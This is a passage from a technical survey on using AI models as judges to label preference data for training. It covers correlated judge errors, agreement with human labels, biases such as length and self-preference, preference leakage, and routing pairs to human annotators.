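Ranking seven answers gives 21 pairs, but their labels all depend on the same ranking, so one mistake can make several of them wrong. If GPT-4 mistakenly puts the worst answer first, six labels are wrong. Its rankings were also unstable. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the answers each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked answers came top in all five rankings, and only 20.2% of bottom-ranked answers came bottom in all five.

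Devine combined the five rankings by giving each answer points for its position, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In five of six languages, training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings gave results at least as good as training on all of them. Both versions used the combined rankings, so this comparison tested the filtering and not the extra votes.

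A consistency filter also keeps labels that are consistently wrong. GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 26.8 points out of 35, while the next model's answers averaged 21.5. GPT-4's answers may have been the best, but a consistent preference for its own writing could produce the same gap and would pass the filter.

### What a majority can correct

If three voters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

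0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Nine such voters would reach 90%. Three voters who always make the same mistakes stay at 70%, however good the voting rule.

Repeated votes from one judge fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse answer is longer. Its overall accuracy is 70%. A majority of three raises accuracy on the easier pairs to 90% but lowers it on the others to 22%, for a total of 76%. With unlimited votes, the total would approach 80%, because the majority would almost always be wrong on the remaining fifth.

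| Where the votes come from | Errors a majority can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, asked repeatedly | Verdicts that change between attempts or with the order of the answers | Whatever the judge gets wrong most of the time |
| One judge, with several prompts | Mistakes caused by one wording of the criteria | The model's own tastes and gaps in knowledge |
| Several models | One model's quirks, such as favouring its own answers | Tastes and gaps that the models share |

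Models from different companies often make the same errors. Cui and colleagues compared their own chat model with rival models on three benchmarks, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and human annotators as judges. On the first benchmark, their model won 78.5% of comparisons according to the annotators, 83.9% according to GPT-4 and 95.1% according to Claude. In the same order, the figures were 68.1%, 57.1% and 59.6% on the second benchmark, and 46.3%, 61.0% and 73.5% on the third. Both AI judges overestimated the model's win rate on the first and third benchmarks and underestimated it on the second, so averaging their verdicts would not have cancelled the error.

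### Nine judges worth two votes

Statisticians measure this overlap with the effective number of votes. When n voters make independent errors, the variance of their average vote is 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of rho, the fraction rises to (1 + (n − 1)·rho)/n. Setting this equal to 1/n_eff gives the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

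n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·rho)

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/rho. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth no more than 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is different from preference labelling. Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent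 voters with the same error rates.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also tested preference labels directly, on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, and the result was slightly worse. The correlation between judges was 0.44, which made the panel equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%, but a developer would need some trusted labels to find out which judge was best.

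Choosing judges from different companies helped less than expected. On the sentence task, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy also made little difference. Asking all the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

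### Twenty-one judges worth two and a half

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) tested a larger panel and found that it was worth a similar number of independent votes, but its results were more favourable to voting. The study combined seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check product data at Amazon. The judges decided whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it or left it unclear. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

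The correlation between votes was 0.53 for different prompts to one model and 0.34 for different models. By the formula, three prompts to one model are worth about 1.5 independent votes, while three models are worth about 1.8. Accuracy averaged 89.9% for one model with three prompts and was 91.8% for three models with one prompt each. A developer making three calls is therefore better off using three models than prompting one model three times.

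The full panel reached 95.2%, against 92.1% for the best single judge. This seems to contradict Kohli's finding, but Scarinci and colleagues made their reference labels in a way that favoured the panel. A program had produced a label for each product, and the researchers accepted it without human review if the panel's majority agreed. They accepted 89% of the labels this way, and the panel was correct on all of those by definition.

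An expert's check of 400 accepted labels suggests that about 2% of all the reference labels are wrong in this way. If the best judge was right on about three-quarters of those mislabelled products, its true accuracy matched the panel's. Kohli's comparison is fairer because the reference labels did not depend on the panel's votes.

Knowing which votes were unanimous may be more useful than the extra accuracy of a majority vote. The expert checked 100 of the Amazon labels on which all 21 judges had agreed and found no errors, so an error rate above about 3% is unlikely for those labels. But on Kohli's sentence task, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Developers should therefore check a sample of unanimous labels on their own task before trusting the rest.

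### Another vote or another pair?

A developer who can pay for three calls to a judge can use them to vote on one pair or to label three different pairs once each. Labelling three pairs is often the better use of the money, because training averages out random errors across pairs. By the earlier formula, a label with error rate e carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a perfect one. Three labels that are each 70% accurate therefore carry 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 of a perfect label's information. One label from three independent votes of the same accuracy is 78.4% accurate and carries only 0.32, or less if the votes tend to share the same errors.

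Extra votes make more sense when producing the answers takes much more time or money than judging them, as when an agent works for hours on each one. Voting can also correct a bias that only one judge has. If one judge in three favours its own answers, the other two will usually outvote it, whereas giving each judge a third of the pairs leaves the bias in a third of the labels. Neither method removes a bias that all three judges share, such as favouring long answers.

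## How closely do model labels match human ones, and which biases do they pass on?

On many tasks, recent model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their labels may still be worse for training, because their mistakes can consistently favour certain kinds of answer, which an agreement rate doesn't show. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, neat formatting and text that resembles their own, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same biases.

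### How to read an agreement rate

Suppose a person and an AI judge each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right (64% of pairs) or both are wrong (4%), so their agreement rate is 68%. Even a perfect judge would agree with this person on only 80% of pairs. A judge with a 68% agreement rate can therefore be as accurate as the person.

Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the judge only 70%, but the judge's mistakes include all of the person's. They agree on the 70% of pairs that both get right and the 20% that both get wrong, for a total of 90%. A perfect judge would agree with the person on only 80%. The judge and the person could share mistakes like this if both tend to pick the longer answer.

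An agreement rate is easier to interpret next to a human rate measured the same way. Bansal and colleagues took the majority choice of three people on 500 pairs, then checked how well a fourth person and GPT-3.5 matched it. The person scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 60.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because a label earned half a point if it was a tie and the majority choice was not, or the reverse. Calling every pair a tie would therefore have scored at least 50%.

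Many studies compare the judge with a majority of people but compare the people only with each other, which favours the judge. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, while their majority is right on 90%. A judge with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would match that majority 74% of the time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns of this problem in its own results. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found it in the grading of code summaries and commit messages, where pooling human labels often made judges appear to match or surpass people who disagreed.

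The best-known agreement figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who collected votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the MT-Bench questions. With ties excluded, which removed about a third of the comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of pairs and two people agreed on 81%. If all mistakes were independent, these rates would mean that people were right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 66% of pairs in both turns of the conversations, while two people agreed on 63% in one turn and 67% in the other.

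The agreement rate also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4's labels matched human ones on about 70% of pairs when the two models were similar in strength, and on nearly all pairs when one was much stronger. A developer who labels several answers from the same model can expect a rate close to 70%.

When people and GPT-4 disagreed, the person may sometimes have been wrong. After seeing GPT-4's reasoning, people called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. A fluent explanation can also persuade someone who was right, so these figures don't show how often GPT-4 was correct.

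### Recent judges, task by task

Recent papers compare newer AI judges with people on several kinds of work. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares them on whether a chatbot's reply shows a given undesirable behaviour, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) on whether a source supports a claim. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares them on professional tasks, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) on research reports written by AI.

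| Task | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Chat behaviour | GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Factual support | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% and 95.0% (two annotators) | n/a |
| Factual support | GPT-5.2 | 82.4% and 94.1% (two annotators) | n/a |
| Professional work | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.9% | 64.7% in a related study |
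| Research reports | GPT-5.5 | 68% | Below 68% |

Agreement was high when the judge checked one specific thing and much lower when it weighed the overall quality of expert work. People also disagreed more on expert work, so the lower rates don't show that the judges were worse at it. The expert samples are also tiny. The 71.9% comes from 32 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, and the 68% comes from ten pairs of reports.

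The factual results depend on the annotator. GPT-5.2 disagreed with one annotator on 18 of 102 claims, and in 12 of those it rejected a claim the annotator had accepted. It seems to have applied the rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator did, so a developer who wanted that rule enforced might prefer its labels.

Code and mathematics allow a stricter test, because one answer can be objectively correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains difficult pairs of this kind from coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and GPT-4o picked the correct answer in only 56.6% of them. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the small Qwen3 8B was right on 60.3% of the coding pairs. Neither result is strong evidence about the best judges of late 2026, but both show how hard it can be to label code without running it.

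A judge can also approve a mistake that it would not make itself. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of failures to three by having GPT-4 solve each problem first and then giving it that solution as a reference.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most labels are the same. If a judge and a person each accept 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 82%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four judges on reports about disasters. All four passed 70% raw agreement, but only one reached a kappa of 0.7. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on reports written by professionals and 0.47 on reports written by machines. Preference labels mostly concern machine-written text, so a judge validated on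 human writing may do worse in practice.

### Adding one flaw at a time

Agreement rates can't show why a judge chose an answer, so researchers change one feature of a pair and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 biases this way in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, starting with human-labelled pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. For most biases, a model added the misleading feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better.

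In one example, the better answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse answer states the opposite but cites an invented reference book. A verdict has flipped if the judge picks the better answer before the change and the worse one afterwards. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that flipped. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the overall loss of accuracy across all the biases tested.

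| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Position | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 52.8% | 21.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 45.8% | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 9.1% | 4.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 2.1 points |
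| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | n/a | 1.5 points |

The flip rates exaggerate the biases of the better judges, because some verdicts change for no clear reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so only the difference of 93 is good evidence of bias. On the other hand, the checking model could be fooled too, so it may have removed some of the pairs on which a misleading feature works best. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

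### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest of these to correct, by asking again with the answers swapped. Its cause can be the names given to the assistants rather than the order of their answers. The early Claude model chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of pairs with default names such as "Assistant A", but in only 11.2% after Zheng and colleagues replaced those names. It then favoured the second answer more often. Neutral names are therefore a sensible precaution.

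A developer with access to the judge's weights can also reduce position bias by switching off some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that switching off the main heads contributing to the bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads they had chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others.

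Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list at the start. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Lai and colleagues had a model lengthen the worse answers in RewardBench, which raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 58.5%. When they cut the answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 24.6%.

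People don't always share AI judges' preference for longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 human choices between answers to scientific questions and found no clear effect of length. Two of the four AI judges it tested, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, strongly favoured longer answers to the same questions. Adding a prompt instruction to counter length bias changed at most 3% of verdicts.

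When Mukherjee and Sitaram told judges to ignore both length and position, the judges were right 61.7% of the time. That was better than the 56.8% for their ordinary verdicts, but only slightly better than the 60.0% reached by averaging both answer orders without any instruction. The researchers also removed the direction in a judge's internal activations that represents length. This eliminated the preference for longer answers, but the judge agreed with people no more often than before.

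Their classifier, which reads the judge's activations, did better in the same comparison and was right 68.2% of the time with 256 human labels. Nearly all of the advantage came from two benchmarks on which length strongly predicts the human label. A developer can check for this in advance by measuring how well length alone predicts a small set of human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading the activations only if length correctly predicts at least about 75% of those labels.

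### Formatting and citations

Formatting now biases some judges more than length does. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attractive formatting on the worse answer flipped 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, twice as many as extra length did.

Adding citations to wrong answers had a smaller effect in Zhou and colleagues' study, but judges and people also seem to value real citations differently. Hou and colleagues estimated how an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. For people, citing a wider range of sources added 1.8 percentage points, while including more citations subtracted 3.5. For the judges, a wider range added between 5.2 and 7.5 points. More citations made no clear difference with two judges, but lowered an answer's chance by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained to judge.

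The human annotators could open the sources but the judges couldn't, so a judge can reward an answer for appearing well sourced even if the sources don't support it. These estimates come from existing answers, so some unmeasured difference between answers with many and few sources could explain part of the effect.

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove such biases by training judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. The share of correct verdicts that flipped fell from 33.3% with ordinary training to 12.2% for a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 31.2% to 9.3% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 1.5 and 2.6 points respectively, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

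The training may have overcorrected. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs but 83.7% of the pairs with misleading features, which should have been harder. It had apparently learned that an answer with these features is usually worse. This holds in the test for features such as citations and formatting, because the researchers added them only to the worse answer. In real use, the model could score a good answer too low because it has citations and clear headings.

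### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

AI judges often rate their own answers highly, but this may reflect the quality of the answers rather than bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to tell whether the models favoured their own answers. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives each of its own answers and subtracts a trusted score for the same answer.

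*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares where eight judges ranked the same medical answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models showed almost no preference for their own work once writing style was removed from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200. They then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the difference was 0.003 points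 on a seven-point scale.

These results may both be right, because a medical answer reflects a model's style and what it has learned about medicine, while a selection of story elements reflects neither. A model may make an error in a medical answer and then approve the same error as a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem between models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, which could hold back a policy that has begun to outperform its judge.

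Uncertainty can look like self-preference too. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore checks whether the judge would be as likely to choose a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of measured self-preference. Labels that favour the judge's own answers will mislead training whatever the cause.

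Self-preference comes partly from telling a judge which work is its own. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was its own, the judge scored it about 0.4 points higher than when they said the same selection came from another model. The effect was as large when the statement was false. Labelling prompts should therefore never mention who wrote an answer, which is an easy change to make.

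### Whose opinions does a judge reproduce?

An AI judge may agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers' combined ratings were statistically reliable, so they weren't choosing at random. They seem to have valued different things from the experts, whose ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A developer who wants labels that reflect ordinary users would therefore need to check the judge against ordinary users' ratings, since a judge can agree closely with experts and still not match what ordinary users prefer.

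A judge that usually agrees with the relevant annotators can still be consistently stricter or more lenient than they are. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall agreement with the human majority. It disagreed with them on the completeness of seven of the 30 answers, and was stricter every time. If it were equally likely to be stricter or more lenient, the chance of all seven disagreements going in the same direction would be less than 2%. Labels from this judge would push a policy towards longer, more exhaustive answers than these annotators wanted.

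Zhou and colleagues also tested whether statements about identity affect verdicts by adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer. Mentions of gender flipped 10.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 18.9% of o4-mini's, while mentions of race flipped 12.7% and 25.5% respectively. For one reward model, mentions of race flipped 55.0% of correct verdicts. Some judges may have penalized the added sentence because it was irrelevant to the question. Whatever the cause, a policy trained with a reward model this sensitive could learn to treat people differently.

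### From biased labels to a biased model

A bias in the judge matters most if training passes it on. *BiasScope* tests whether this happens with UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4. Lai and colleagues first looked for biases that no one had listed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the worse answers in RewardBench to add features known to bias judges, such as extra length. A smaller model judged the pairs and explained its choices, and the large model searched the mistaken explanations for new biases. The researchers kept a new bias if adding the matching feature to the worse answers in JudgeBench raised the smaller model's error rate.

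This process found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven models, including a preference for unusual information and for answers that copy the source text exactly. Some may not be real, because a bias counted if it increased errors at all. Together, though, the biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 points.

Lai and colleagues then trained two models with DPO on UltraFeedback, and again on a version whose rejected answers showed the biases they had found. They tested how often each model picked the wrong answer in RewardBench.

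| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback | After DPO on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

Training on the original labels made both models worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Mistral's decline was widespread, with its error rate rising from 13.6% to 22.9% on safety questions and from 10.9% to 16.1% on reasoning. With the altered data, neither model got worse overall, although Mistral still made more safety errors than before training.

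These are errors in judging answers, and the models' own writing may have changed differently. The researchers also used RewardBench to find the biases, so the altered data may suit that benchmark particularly well. Because one Qwen model rewrote the rejected answers, the trained models could have learned to avoid its style, as can happen when models train on answers from two fixed models. The rise in errors after ordinary training doesn't have these problems, so it is more reliable.

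Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled pairs from LLMBar, the benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse, with the same judge's verdicts, with a classifier applied to the judge's activations, and with the original human labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. On new pairs, the model trained on verdicts was right 46.3% of the time, worse than guessing. The classifier's labels raised this to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% for human labels.

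LLMBar is an extreme case, and the test had only 80 pairs. On RewardBench 2, the classifier's labels raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 93.1%, and the gain disappeared on datasets where length predicted the human label poorly. The classifier also needs some human labels.

### When the judge also grades the result

A developer may not notice an inherited bias if the same judge labels the training data and grades the trained model. Suppose training makes a model's answers longer but no better, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The new model will then win 60% of the judge's comparisons with the old one, while readers with no preference for length would be evenly split.

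Many reported gains have this weakness. For example, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one version of WildFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, graded the trained models on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark's length correction helps with a shared preference for longer answers, but not with other shared preferences.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that it and a rival judge give that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win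 rate and the rival's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. It depended heavily on how the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relationship between the judge and the source of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
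| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Preference labels leaked much less than text. When Li and colleagues used the judges only to choose between pairs of answers and trained the students with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. In the symmetrical example, that would mean win rates of about 53% and 47%. A preference label gives the student less of the judge's style to copy, because other models can write the answers. This doesn't apply to datasets in which the judge also writes the preferred answer.

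The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking them would not be a useful way to detect a conflict of interest. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, which shows that the students had learned distinctive patterns. Rewriting answers to remove their style before grading reduced the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

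Using a judge from another company is a common precaution. It removes the direct link, but the near-zero leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama may mean that these two judges have similar preferences, which would make either a poor check on the other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges from different companies shared errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels.

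Human labels can reveal a bias that two AI judges share. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured those models 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Warning it about the bias did not reduce the gap, and asking it to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

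## Where are human labels still worth their cost?

Human labels are most valuable for pairs that an AI judge is likely to get wrong, and for measuring, on a random sample, how much the judge's choices differ from people's. For many everyday tasks, such as summarizing a forum post, models trained on AI labels have done about as well as models trained on human labels, but it is hard to tell which pairs need a human label.

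### The same training with two sets of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, compared AI labels with human ones by training the same small model on each. People had already labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot answers, and Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled them again. Human raters then compared each trained model's output with the starting model's. For summaries, they preferred the model trained on AI labels in 71% of comparisons and the one trained on human labels in 73%. For helpful chat, they did so in 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. After a correction for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 59% and 61%, so much of the apparent gain with both kinds of label came from longer summaries.

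AI labels did better on harmlessness. Raters found 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either kind of training.

These results are surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting what people would choose. On summaries they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels, and on helpful chat 67.8% compared with 76.0%. A reward model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it trains. The experiment also used similar amounts of AI-labelled and human-labelled data. At the paper's prices, 10,000 human labels cost as much as about 112,000 AI labels, so a developer with a fixed budget could have bought far more AI labels than human ones.

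Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone. On the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes, neither the original labels nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement once the researchers had corrected for length.

Human labels did better in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used 10,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. Crowdworkers compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. LLaMA won 44% of comparisons before preference training, 50% after training on GPT-4's labels and 55% after training on crowdworkers' labels. The gap between the two trained models has a margin of error of about five points, so chance could almost explain it. The training labels and the grades also seem to have come from the same small group of crowdworkers, which would favour the model trained on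 their preferences.

The human labels cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. Dubois and colleagues also built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts, at 0.6 cents per label, and flipped a quarter of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. After training on these labels, LLaMA scored 43%, no better than before. With a quarter of the labels flipped, training needs four times as much data, so the 10,000 noisy labels were worth about 2,500 clean ones. The pool was useful for finding which training methods work best with human labels, but a developer who wants a good model should leave out the noise.

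Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *RLTHF* using labels from GPT-4o, but had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers. The table shows how often each trained model won.

| Study | Task | Opponent | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Summaries | Starting model | 71% | 73% | People |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Helpful chat | Starting model | 63% | 64% | People |
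| Dubois and colleagues | General instructions | Davinci003 | 50% | 55% | People |
| Xu and colleagues | Summaries | Starting model | 59.2% | 60.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Xu and colleagues | Chat | Starting model | 49.2% | 55.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

AI labels nearly matched human ones on summaries in both studies. The evidence for chat is less clear, since GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement in the last row. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

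Whether human labels give better results can also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled pairs with a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, and four people graded the trained models. The classifier's labels gave better results than 50,000 original human labels with IPO, a relative of DPO, but worse results with DPO itself, which is more sensitive to label errors. Even with DPO, the classifier's labels gave better results than random labels.

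An AI judge's average accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. *HRLAIF* found that AI labels were less accurate on certain types of task, which left the reward model poor at judging whether answers were correct. A developer in that position needs people to label only the pairs that the judge gets wrong.

### Sending some pairs to people

Routing means sending each pair to a person or an AI judge, depending on where a human label should help most. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels. The router chooses the mix with the highest predicted performance. The method requires an initial set of pairs that both people and an AI have labelled.

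A router can also be a language model following a written prompt. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), such a model decides whether a person or the AI should answer each question before either has tried it. The prompt instructs it to choose the AI by default, because the AI outperforms non-experts on most of the benchmark. It should choose a person only when a question fits one of a few narrow patterns where non-experts with internet access clearly do better.

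The method of Xu and colleagues finds likely mistakes in labels that already exist. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The developer then checks how strongly the reward model supports each label:

- If the recorded winner scores 3 and the loser 0, the label fits the general pattern, and the developer keeps it.
- If the winner scores 1 and the loser 1.2, the label is doubtful, and a person checks it.
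- If the winner scores 0 and the loser 3, the label is probably wrong, and the developer reverses it without asking anyone.

The cut-off points depend on the spread of scores. The next reward model trains on the AI labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated several times to give them more weight. After about five rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

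On chat, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs, and on summaries from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. A human label for a selected pair improved accuracy more than one for a randomly chosen pair, by a factor of 15.9 on chat and 5.3 on summaries. It was also essential to give the human labels extra weight and leave out doubtful AI labels. In a test without these two steps, accuracy on chat stayed near 75%.

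Policies trained on the routed labels won 58.1% of comparisons on chat and 62.3% on summaries, about two points more in each case than policies trained entirely on human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method removed some of the noise in the human data. But Claude graded these answers too, and the paper gives no margins of error for these small gaps.

The savings could be large. Suppose a human label costs a dollar and an AI label costs a cent. Labelling 100,000 pairs would cost $100,000 with people alone, $1,000 with AI alone and about $7,000 with people checking 6% of the AI's labels. These totals exclude the cost of training several reward models.

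Savings on this scale may not be possible with ordinary annotators, because human corrections help less when annotators disagree. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained entirely on human labels from similar datasets predicted only 72% to 79% of new human choices, because people are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues' accuracy of nearly 90% suggests that their labels were unusually consistent, either because of how they prepared the data or who labelled it.

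This kind of routing can also miss a bias that the reward model inherits from GPT-4o, such as a preference for longer answers, because the biased labels look reliable and people rarely check them. Xu and colleagues do ask people about a few of the pairs that look most reliable, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to reveal a judge that has misunderstood the task, but probably not one with a moderate bias.

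### When the judge changes its mind

The simplest routing rule is to run the AI judge twice on each pair of answers, swapping their order, and send the pair to people if the verdict changes. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used this rule with GPT-4 as the judge in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, and had three people vote if the verdict changed or was a tie. They used it only to compare finished models, on 300 prompts, but a developer could label training data the same way.

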